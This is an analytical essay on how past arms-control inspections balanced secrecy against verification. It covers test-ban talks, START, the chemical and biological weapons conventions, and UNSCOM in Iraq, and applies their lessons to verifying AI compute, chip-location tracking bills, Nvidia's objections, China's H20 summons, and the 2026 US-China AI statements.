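The trade groups that objected to American reporting rules were responding to their own government. Under a treaty, the inspectors come from abroad, and governments were arguing about foreign inspectors long before large AI models existed. If the risk to military secrets determines whether a treaty is possible, governments should have refused inspections that put those secrets at risk and accepted those that exposed only business secrets. Declassified telegrams, letters and official statements allow a rough check of this prediction.

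### The pressures on negotiators

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker lists eleven pressures that shaped talks on nuclear inspections. Negotiators wanted checks that worked and that countries could comply with. They wanted to protect state and commercial secrets, limit cost and disruption, keep their forces safe from attack and keep their industries competitive. They also cared about privacy rights, national sovereignty and equal treatment, and disliked passing new laws. Finally, they had to satisfy particular people. For example, New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, required the United States and Russia to share data from missile test flights because some senators insisted on it, although the chief American negotiator thought verification did not need the data.

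"Privacy rights" in this list refers to governments' worry that inspectors would demand entry to any building in the country, including places where a constitution limits searches. They were not worried about personal data, because a uranium store holds very little of it.

Baker's list groups state and commercial secrets together and does not say which mattered more. Two years later, Baker and colleagues ranked security above trade secrets and wrote that avoiding serious security leaks had been "politically crucial". They cite Baker's review and the work of Coe and Vaynman, whose theory is about military secrets, so individual cases are a better test of that ranking.

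### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) said that the United States had cut its request from 12–20 inspections a year to 8–10, and that he hoped the Soviet Union would raise its offer of two or three. A few months later the Americans were asking for seven, and the Soviet Union was still offering three.

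Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had long said that he feared spies. The State Department's *Telegram 2888 from Moscow, May 24* records him saying in 1961 that control posts for a test ban would be "merely spying organizations". The department's *Editorial Note* reprints an account by the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, who met him in July 1962. Thompson thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but probably cared even more about concealing his "relative weakness". If so, inspections could have harmed the Soviet Union more by finding few missiles than by finding many.

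At the same meeting, Khrushchev objected to a separate American plan for disarmament in stages. He said the Americans would have to know the total number of missiles to check a 30% cut. A treaty that capped the share of computing used for AI research would raise the same problem, because a Verifier would have to know the total amount of computing to check the share.

Kennedy would accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site, provided they could confirm they had reached the right place and examine a limited area around it. He acknowledged that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive military site, and believed the two sides could make some arrangement for that.

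His science adviser, Wiesner, proposed such an arrangement in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. The Kuril Islands had 38% of Soviet earthquakes and Kamchatka had 35%. Both areas were remote, and most of their territory contained few military secrets. The United States could accept Khrushchev's three inspections a year for the whole country and add three that it could use only in those two areas, except around a missile test range. Wiesner judged that this would deter cheating about as well as six inspections anywhere.

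For example, suppose 80 tremors remain unexplained over two years, 60 of them in the remote areas. Twelve inspections that the Americans could use anywhere would cover 15% of the tremors. Wiesner's scheme also provides twelve, but six are for the remote areas only. If the Americans also used three of their six unrestricted inspections there, they would cover nine of the 60 tremors in the remote areas and three of the 20 elsewhere, which is 15% in both places. The Soviet Union would face the same chance of detection, but inspectors could visit the more sensitive parts of the country, outside the remote areas, at most six times instead of twelve.

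Wiesner actually recommended a five-year quota of 15 inspections nationwide and ten in the Kurils, with up to seven in any one year. This would have kept to Khrushchev's average of three a year for the country as a whole while letting Washington carry out its seven in a year when it needed them.

Khrushchev instead withdrew his offer. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev would not agree to a single inspection, although he would still accept automatic seismic stations. When Harriman repeated Kennedy's assurance that the Americans did not intend to spy, Khrushchev compared them to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, and Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away. The three governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under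 water, where they could verify compliance without inspectors, and went on testing underground.

Fear of spying may not be the whole explanation. Wiesner thought that Khrushchev might not want a ban, might be bargaining hard or might be unable to go above three because of politics at home. At the July meeting Khrushchev also offered to admit Western inspectors to railroad junctions, airfields, ports and main roads, to prevent either side from secretly gathering forces for a surprise attack. He wanted Soviet inspectors on Western territory in return, and he refused to include missile bases when Harriman asked. The offer suggests that he objected less to the presence of foreign inspectors than to what they might find, since inspectors at a railroad junction would stay there, while those investigating a tremor could go almost anywhere. But he also risked little by making the offer, because by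 his own account the West had already backed away from a similar plan.

Three and seven were both political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept and, as Daley points out, neither was a seismologist's figure. The Soviet Union refused inspectors again in the talks that led to the SALT I agreements of 1972, also for fear of espionage, and the two sides relied on satellites to count missile launchers. In both cases governments still reached an agreement, but it covered only what they could check from outside. An AI treaty on those terms could limit the number and size of data centers but not what the chips inside them do.

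### Covered warheads and civilian reactors

From 1987 the two powers did admit each other's inspectors, first under a treaty that banned medium-range missiles and then under START and New START, which limited long-range weapons. They disclosed their bases and accepted between 10 and 28 inspections a year, depending on the treaty. Soviet politics had changed, and negotiators had also found ways to limit what inspectors saw.

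Most inspections consisted of counting and measuring. Under New START, the host showed inspectors the opened front of a missile with a soft cover over the warheads, so that they could count the warheads without learning their design. Hosts checked the visitors' equipment on arrival and escorted them everywhere. Monitors stationed outside a missile factory could not go in.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a similar solution for the medium-range treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a radiation detector because the two missiles' different warhead arrangements gave off different patterns of neutrons.

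START also let either side suspend almost the entire inspection system while it dispersed its forces to survive a possible attack. The treaty set no limit on how often or for how long a country could do this, though both sides agreed that it should happen only rarely and in a crisis.

Business secrets mattered more in the civilian nuclear industry. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit power reactors and fuel plants to check that nobody diverts material to a bomb, and they work close to valuable technology such as centrifuge designs. According to Baker, Japan pressed for especially strict rules on what inspectors could disclose. Countries without nuclear weapons also feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers responded by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection, which reportedly did much to win the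 others over.

The IAEA's record on confidentiality appears to be good. In an older report quoted by Baker, the agency reported no substantiated case of unauthorized disclosure since 1970 and no complaint about one from an inspected government. However, the agency was reporting on itself, and a company whose design leaked might never trace the leak to an inspector.

Commercial interests weakened the system in places. Major uranium and thorium producers, for example, opposed checks on mining and ore processing. The largest gap was that early agreements were designed to check only the sites a country had declared, which had more to do with sovereignty and misplaced confidence in intelligence agencies. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret sites, and Iraq did some of its work in buildings next to declared facilities. The 1991 Gulf War exposed how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Dozens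 of countries then accepted stronger agreements that let inspectors into many more places, often at 24 hours' notice, because they now valued detection more, even though their secrets were no less valuable than before.

The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes have never had to open their weapons plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the world's broadest inspection system leaves out some of the most sensitive sites.

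### Why chemical plants opened and biological ones did not

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, put both military and business secrets at risk. Inspectors make routine visits to declared plants, and any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country. In 1984 the United States proposed challenge inspections anywhere, with no right of refusal. By 1991, after considering more carefully what foreigners might see at its own secret sites, it had joined Britain and others in asking for more protection for the inspected country.

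The result was managed access, which British officials had tried out in practice inspections of military sites. Under the convention's rules for challenge inspections, a host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may have inspectors choose some buildings to enter instead of seeing them all. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, so that a sample does not reveal what else the plant makes. A host that limits access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way.

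American chemical companies helped make the system acceptable. Their trade association advised negotiators, companies hosted trial inspections, and the industry lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention. The industry had a commercial reason to support ratification, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join.

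Under the American law that put the convention into effect, a company can refuse to admit inspectors, but the government can then ask a court for a warrant. The president can block an inspection altogether on national security grounds. This modestly supports the ranking, since Congress gave state secrets stronger protection than trade secrets. No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so it is unclear whether managed access would settle a real dispute over a military site.

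The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. Negotiators had spent six and a half years on a protocol to add them when the United States rejected the draft on July 25, 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the draft would endanger national security and confidential business information without improving anyone's ability to detect violations (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

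Mahley compared the chemical and biological industries. The ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses, but for economic reasons only a limited number of plants make them. Those plants are easy to recognize because toxic and corrosive materials need special equipment. Negotiators could require countries to declare every such plant, and an undeclared one would look suspicious. In biology, almost any facility of some size could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of these facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing.

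The protocol would therefore have covered only some sites, and inspectors would have visited only some of those. If countries declared one relevant site in ten and inspectors visited one in ten of the declared sites each year, a typical site would have a 1% chance of a visit in a given year. The chance would be even lower for a cheat, who would choose a site that did not have to be declared.

Mahley's examples of business secrets were ordinary facts about a plant. Its total capacity could show how large a market the company expected, and the arrangement of its equipment could reveal an efficient process. A company would have to conceal a great deal to protect such facts, and doing so could attract suspicion. An earlier draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, the negotiating body, had an annex on confidentiality, but Mahley considered the protections in the final text inadequate. American drug makers,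 unlike American chemical companies, had also resisted routine visits.

Mahley used stronger language about military secrets. The United States had the most extensive biodefense program that any participant had described, so it had the most to lose. If countries had to declare all their biodefense work, he said, the risk to sensitive information would become "truly unbearable". If they could leave some out, a country could cheat by hiding a weapons program in its undeclared work. That September, press reports revealed that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts, and that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called both projects defensive, but some of this secret work would have been awkward to explain to an inspector.

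By his own account, though, Mahley would have rejected the protocol even if it had leaked no confidential information. He said American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce accurate or complete information. Supporters of the protocol thought this was the wrong standard, because they had never expected certainty. They wanted to make cheating riskier and give innocent countries a way to answer false accusations. The full title of a paper by Pearson, Dando and Sims is *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol: A Huge Mistake Based on Illogical Assessments*. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, had testified at a House hearing two weeks before the speech that the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws, according to the official summary of Mahley's testimony in *The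 Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

It is also unclear whether the protocol would have survived without the American rejection. The Acronym Institute counted about fifty countries in favor of finishing the talks, but reported that some diplomats suspected others of backing the text only to embarrass Washington. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway, because some states had wanted to weaken the convention all along. Mahley complained that some delegations wanted to abolish existing export controls in exchange for accepting inspections.

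His speech also contains unusually direct evidence on how governments rank secrets. That week another delegation had asked for all references to confidential business information to be deleted, arguing that only a few advanced countries worried about such information, while national security information concerned every state. This may explain much of the ranking, since every government has military secrets but few have leading companies to protect. In an AI treaty between the United States and China, both governments would have military secrets and leading companies to protect.

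Chemical and biological inspections put similar kinds of secrets at risk, yet within a few years the same government accepted the chemical ones and refused the biological ones. The clearest difference is that officials believed visits to chemical plants would catch cheating, so they tolerated some exposure. They did not believe biological visits would, so even a modest risk to secrets seemed unacceptable.

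### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 war, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give full access to the IAEA and to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which covered missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Amorim (1999), in *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, reported that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and that most of the banned weapons programs were gone.

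In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that the information had helped it choose targets for air strikes the month before. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) says that Kofi Annan had heard only rumors and had no evidence, and that UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, had denied the story. It adds that if the story were true, it would damage disarmament work in Iraq and elsewhere.

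The American government soon confirmed part of it. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, officials acknowledged installing equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. They gave UNSCOM the messages relevant to its work and kept other material for themselves. They blamed Iraq for the overlap, saying that the same services guarded both the weapons and the regime.

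A more serious allegation followed in March. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarizes a *Washington Post* report that cited unnamed American officials. They said technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to its Baghdad headquarters, and had used them to listen to Iraqi military commanders. According to the report, UNSCOM had not known, and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor all denied knowing of such an operation. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman who acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether it had told UNSCOM. He said everything the United States did was meant to support the inspectors.

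Iraq had already stopped the inspections in 1998, before the reports appeared. *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, a section of the British Iraq Inquiry's report, explains that the Security Council replaced UNSCOM partly because of the spying allegations. Governments could give intelligence to the new body but could not expect any back, and its inspectors worked for the United Nations instead of being on loan from their own countries. These rules made it harder for an inspector to report to a spy agency at home, but they would not have stopped anyone from hiding an antenna in a camera relay.

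### How far the ranking holds

| Case | Security secrets at risk | Business secrets at risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Missile sites, and how few there were | Hardly any | No inspectors; underground tests left out |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile forces | Hardly any | No inspectors; satellites only |
| Nuclear safeguards | Few, since the nuclear powers' weapons plants are exempt | Designs of reactors, fuel plants and centrifuges | Inspections in nearly every country |
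| Medium-range missile treaty, START and New START | Warhead designs, missile bases | Some at missile factories | Inspections with covers and escorts |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Activities at military sites | Chemical processes and products | Inspections with managed access |
| Biological protocol, 2001 | Biodefense work | Drug production | Rejected by the United States |
| Iraq, 1991–1998 | The services that protected the regime | Few | Imposed after a war; stopped by Iraq |

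Every refusal in the table involved security secrets, and business secrets alone never prevented an agreement. Baker and colleagues are right to that extent. But governments also signed the missile treaties and the chemical convention, which put security secrets at risk, so the presence of a security secret is a poor predictor of refusal. Refusal seems to depend more on whether negotiators can keep the secret hidden and whether they expect the inspections to work.

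Seven well-known cases are a small sample. Companies also were not parties to these talks. When a trade association persuades its government that a visit would hurt the country's industry, the government presents the objection to the other side as a national interest, and historians may record it as one. Personal data was not an important issue in any of the seven cases, so we cannot tell from them whether governments would rank it above or below other kinds of confidential information.

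### What carries over to AI computing

By Mahley's criteria, large AI data centers resemble chemical plants more than biological laboratories.

| | Chemical plants | Biological facilities | Large AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of relevant sites | Limited | Thousands or tens of thousands in the United States alone | Probably hundreds worldwide |
| Visible from outside | Special equipment | Usually nothing distinctive | Power supply and cooling |
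| Does an undeclared site look suspicious? | Yes | No | Yes, if it is large |
| Simple test for a violation | Sample for listed chemicals | Results often ambiguous | None ready for use |

The 99 sites tracked by Epoch AI hold about 44% of the world's AI compute. There would be about 225 sites in all if the rest were equally large, but they are probably smaller on average, which would make the total higher. The chemical weapons inspectorate made about 240 industry inspections a year before the pandemic, so an organization of similar size could visit most of the important data centers every year or two.

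Some of the old protections would suit these visits. Inspectors could count chips in covered racks, much as they counted warheads under a cloth, and the host could escort inspectors and examine their equipment. A right to suspend inspections in a crisis could make a treaty acceptable to a defense ministry, though it would also create some opportunity to cheat. Wiesner's idea of concentrating inspections where there are few secrets resembles Scher and Thiergart's proposal to keep AI data centers away from military sites.

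Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can extend later. Nuclear inspectors covered research reactors before they covered whole countries, and the two superpowers opened their medium-range missile sites before their long-range ones. By analogy, an AI treaty might begin with commercial data centers. Baker concludes that, with that kind of preparation and with ways to check chips without revealing their contents, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame.

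Verifying how AI chips are used is harder than counting them. The number of warheads on a missile very probably stays the same from one day to the next, but a chip can switch from answering customers to training a model in minutes. Annual visits cannot detect such a switch, so a treaty on chip use would need instruments that stay in the building and send out results. These would resemble UNSCOM's cameras more than START's escorted visits, and the Americans reportedly hid their antennas in the camera relay. The sealed devices and cryptographic proofs now under development are meant to prevent monitoring equipment from being misused in this way, but no past treaty has relied on anything like them.

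Fujimoto and Benz also stress that nuclear inspectors make physical measurements that experts on both sides can check against an agreed standard, while nobody has an equivalent test to show that an AI system is harmless. The lack of such a test is a serious problem for a treaty about what models can do, but less serious for a limit on the amount of training, since the parties would need to agree only on a measure of computing.

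Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison observed that governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies are building AI. A government could decide for itself to show its missiles to a rival, but to open an AI data center it would have to expose machines and models that belong to someone else. The ranking of secrets is also less useful for AI, because trade and military secrets overlap. If an army plans its operations with a commercial model, that model's weights are both a trade secret and a military one.

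Slow negotiations would also be a bigger handicap for compute governance. The biological weapons talks lasted six and a half years. If the computing needed for a given AI capability kept falling threefold each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when talks of that length opened would take about 8 × 10²² when they closed. The threshold in the first draft would then be useless for controlling it.

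Some of the nuclear treaties also rested on rough equality, with each side accepting that the other could destroy it. Daley warns that an AI race may offer no such basis for restraint. If so, governments can learn from past inspections how to design a check, but they can't use that history to predict whether either side would want one.

Precedent is weakest for protecting personal data. Baker expected that negotiators could respect privacy rights by inspecting data centers instead of homes and by using methods that keep information secret. Avoiding homes would address the old worry about searches, but the largest data centers process the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people. Negotiators had no reason to write rules for such data when they arranged inspections of missile bases and chemical plants.

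## Disputes over tracking chips, and what the United States and China have agreed

No AI agreement yet lets one government inspect another's data centers. The monitoring measure closest to becoming American law would check only where exported AI chips are, to stop smugglers from taking them to China. The American chip industry has still fought it, and in 2025 the proposal helped prompt China's internet regulator to summon Nvidia.

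### Finding a chip by timing its replies

To check a chip's location, a server at a known address sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The server also measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance in kilometers is at most

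300 × *t* ÷ 2.

A chip that replies after two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server, and is probably within 200 km because light travels through fiber-optic cable at about two-thirds of its full speed.

Suppose the server is in Singapore, and the chip's export license is for a data center there. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, and no reply from it could arrive in less than 13 milliseconds, so a two-millisecond reply shows that the chip isn't on Hainan. A two-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would prove much less, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. Slow equipment and indirect cables can make a chip in the approved place seem too far away, but they can't make a smuggled chip seem closer than it is. To fake a location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and answer from a computer in the approved place. A smuggler could also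 leave the chip offline, but the missing replies would look suspicious.

Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former physicist, proposed cryptographic challenges of this kind, according to S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025). Foster told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed, and independent experts agreed.

The checker learns which chip answered, that it was switched on and connected, and roughly how far away it was. A circle of 200 km radius covers about 126,000 square kilometers, nearly the area of Greece. The reply contains nothing about the chip's work, whereas checking a job by rerunning it requires the model, the code and the prompts. The replies would matter most at a hidden military site, where they would show the number of chips and their general location.

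### The Chip Security Act and the defense bill

A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Foster, one of its sponsors, had originally planned to also stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export license. The draft described in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, did not require such "kill switches" and prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. It also excluded consumer hardware, as Shavit and other advocates of compute governance recommend.

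The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to the provisions quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips abroad. This could be a timed signal, but the Secretary could choose on-site audits instead. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists declarations by companies as another option.

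On-site audits expose the most information of these options, but they may suit the most secretive owners best, because a site with no outside connection cannot respond to a signal. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents audits as a way to protect such sites.

Rehman, who has no legal training, found a weakness in the audit option. The bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner might have time to hide evidence. Rehman also considers the one-year deadline too long and notes that the May 2025 version had shorter deadlines.

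Lawmakers have since combined the bill with two others that they want to include in the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, summarizes the three:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
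| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of machines that make advanced chips, with 150 days for allied countries to adopt similar controls |

Only the Chip Security Act would track chips. The other two mostly decide who may buy chips, use them or make them.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the sponsors the last approval they needed. On December 3, 2026, he signaled support for the three bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add them to the defense bill. As of December 4, Congress had not released that bill's final text, and none of the three bills was law. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so adding a measure that might fail alone improves its chances. But negotiators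 can still remove provisions, as they did in 2025 with another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act.

### Nvidia's objections and its own tracking software

In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia opposed any built-in control that would let someone disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. It argued that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. It compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the American government, in which researchers found serious flaws.

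Nvidia's post does not mention location checks by name. The company accepts phone-finding features because they are optional software that users control. It cited security and trust as its grounds, and did not argue that outsiders would learn its trade secrets. It also said nothing specific about personal data, despite the word "spyware" in the post's title.

The industry's main argument against the Chip Security Act itself was that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster, who supports the bill, had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

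However, Nvidia's own products support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the software could show which country a chip was in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that Nvidia officially presented it as a way for large cloud companies to manage their machines.

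On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-center chips, a small share of the millions in use.

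Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software may expose more than the timed signal that its critics feared. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, it judges location from both communication delays and server telemetry, the readings that machines report about their own operation. Telemetry can include temperature and power use, which show when a chip is busy. The draft that CSIS described treated telemetry as one of the more invasive methods and postponed any decision on it until after a feasibility study. A customer that doesn't want to reveal how busy its chips are therefore has more reason to object to Nvidia's software than to a check of location alone.

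Commercial interest explains Nvidia's conduct better than secrecy does. In 2025 the company wanted to sell more chips in China, where buyers would probably not want an American tracking device. It also lobbied, with White House support, against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones but would not have required chip tracking. By late 2026 Nvidia had less to lose in China. It had stopped selling H200 chips there under license and told investors to expect no Chinese revenue, although sales of less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter.

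Political pressure had also grown. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia announced the new requirement the same week its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face lawmakers' questions about how its chips had reached China. In May 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. At the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

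The 2025 objections may still have been sincere. A remote shutdown feature would be a tempting target for hackers, and Nvidia has not agreed to build one. But if Nvidia had mainly feared exposing its customers' operations, it probably would not have developed tracking software and then required some of them to use it.

### China's summons over the H20

The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to sell in China while complying with American export controls. The Trump administration effectively banned its sale there in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents.

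Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator said it was concerned because American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and because American experts had said that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. It said it was acting to protect Chinese users' cybersecurity and data security, citing the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

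The regulator's stated aim was network security, and personal privacy appeared only in the name of the third law it cited. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the aim and legal basis in the same way. The regulator did not accuse Nvidia of collecting anyone's personal information or identify any as being at risk. The "Chinese users" it referred to were presumably H20 buyers, most of which are companies.

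The privacy law may have been useful to officials mainly as a source of authority to summon companies. Geopolitechs points to an article in each of the three laws that lets them do so over significant risks. The privacy law's article covers businesses that process personal information. Nvidia sold the chips but did not normally process the data that Chinese companies ran on them, so the privacy law fit the case least well of the three.

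Other Chinese warnings at the time focused on state secrets. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might use hidden features to turn on cameras and microphones or collect data. It suggested using domestic chips in key confidential posts. In August 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using H20s, most strongly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources.

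Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper in reply that its chips had no back doors and no means of remote access or control. A Chinese official could not easily confirm this. For example, a signed location reply might be about 100 bytes long, and a dishonest manufacturer could in principle hide a 32-byte encryption key inside it. This would be far too slow a way to steal model weights, but a single stolen key could decrypt a whole archive. A location check that works as described reveals almost nothing, so the Chinese worry makes more sense as distrust of the chip's designer.

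Remote shutdown is a separate concern from leaks, because an enemy could disable a chip that reveals nothing. For a country that expected a conflict with the United States, this might be worse than a leak. The regulator explicitly named this danger, and Foster's original plan gave some basis for the fear. The draft's ban on disabling chips without due process would do little to reassure the Chinese government, since American officials and courts would decide what process was due.

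China also had economic reasons to discourage sales of the H20. American officials had said publicly that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, and Geopolitechs reports that these remarks increased Chinese skepticism about the chip. Two years earlier, the same regulator had ruled that the American memory maker Micron failed a security review, and some Chinese companies had to stop using its products. China was thus willing to restrict an American supplier on security grounds even when nobody was proposing to track its chips.

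China also has reason to object because the tracking would help enforce an American embargo against it. In July 2026, when American lawmakers moved to put the three chip bills into the defense bill, China condemned the restrictions as a threat to global supply chains, although two of the three bills involve no tracking (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A government cut off from the best chips would object to the system that enforces the restrictions, however little information that system revealed.

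Only China's access to chips is at stake in this dispute, and the United States would run the checks. China's hostility to a check that reveals so little is therefore weak evidence that it wants an advantage rather than secrecy. It is also a poor guide to how China would respond to a treaty that placed the same limits on both countries. The privacy of individual Chinese citizens is the least convincing explanation for the hostility.

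### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, their governments published nearly identical statements on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff article, quotes both. The American statement, in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement, from the State Council, makes the same two commitments but uses the ordinary term for AI.

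Neither passage provides for inspections or regular exchanges of data about chips, data centers or training runs. The incident channel could carry useful information, but the published wording does not define an incident or require either country to report one.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control". Stan (2026) had already used that phrase as the headline of *‘Always under human control’*, a report on Xi's September talks with Trump. Xi said in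 those talks that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

The most specific commitment came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, in a television interview the next day. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

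| Subject | Source of the commitment | Provision for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Matching written statements | None |
| "Joint guardrails", November | Trump's remarks; China's account has only the principle of human control | None |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent's television interview | None |

Human involvement in military decisions would be very hard to verify. Inspectors could count every chip in a country without learning whether an officer had approved a strike or only pressed a button after the software had chosen the target. To find out, they would have to study command procedures and records of real operations, which are among a military's most closely guarded secrets. The lack of a verification procedure therefore fits the theory that the need to expose secrets prevents arms control, but it would also be normal for early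 talks between governments that have not yet decided what to limit.

### What officials and scholars want to verify

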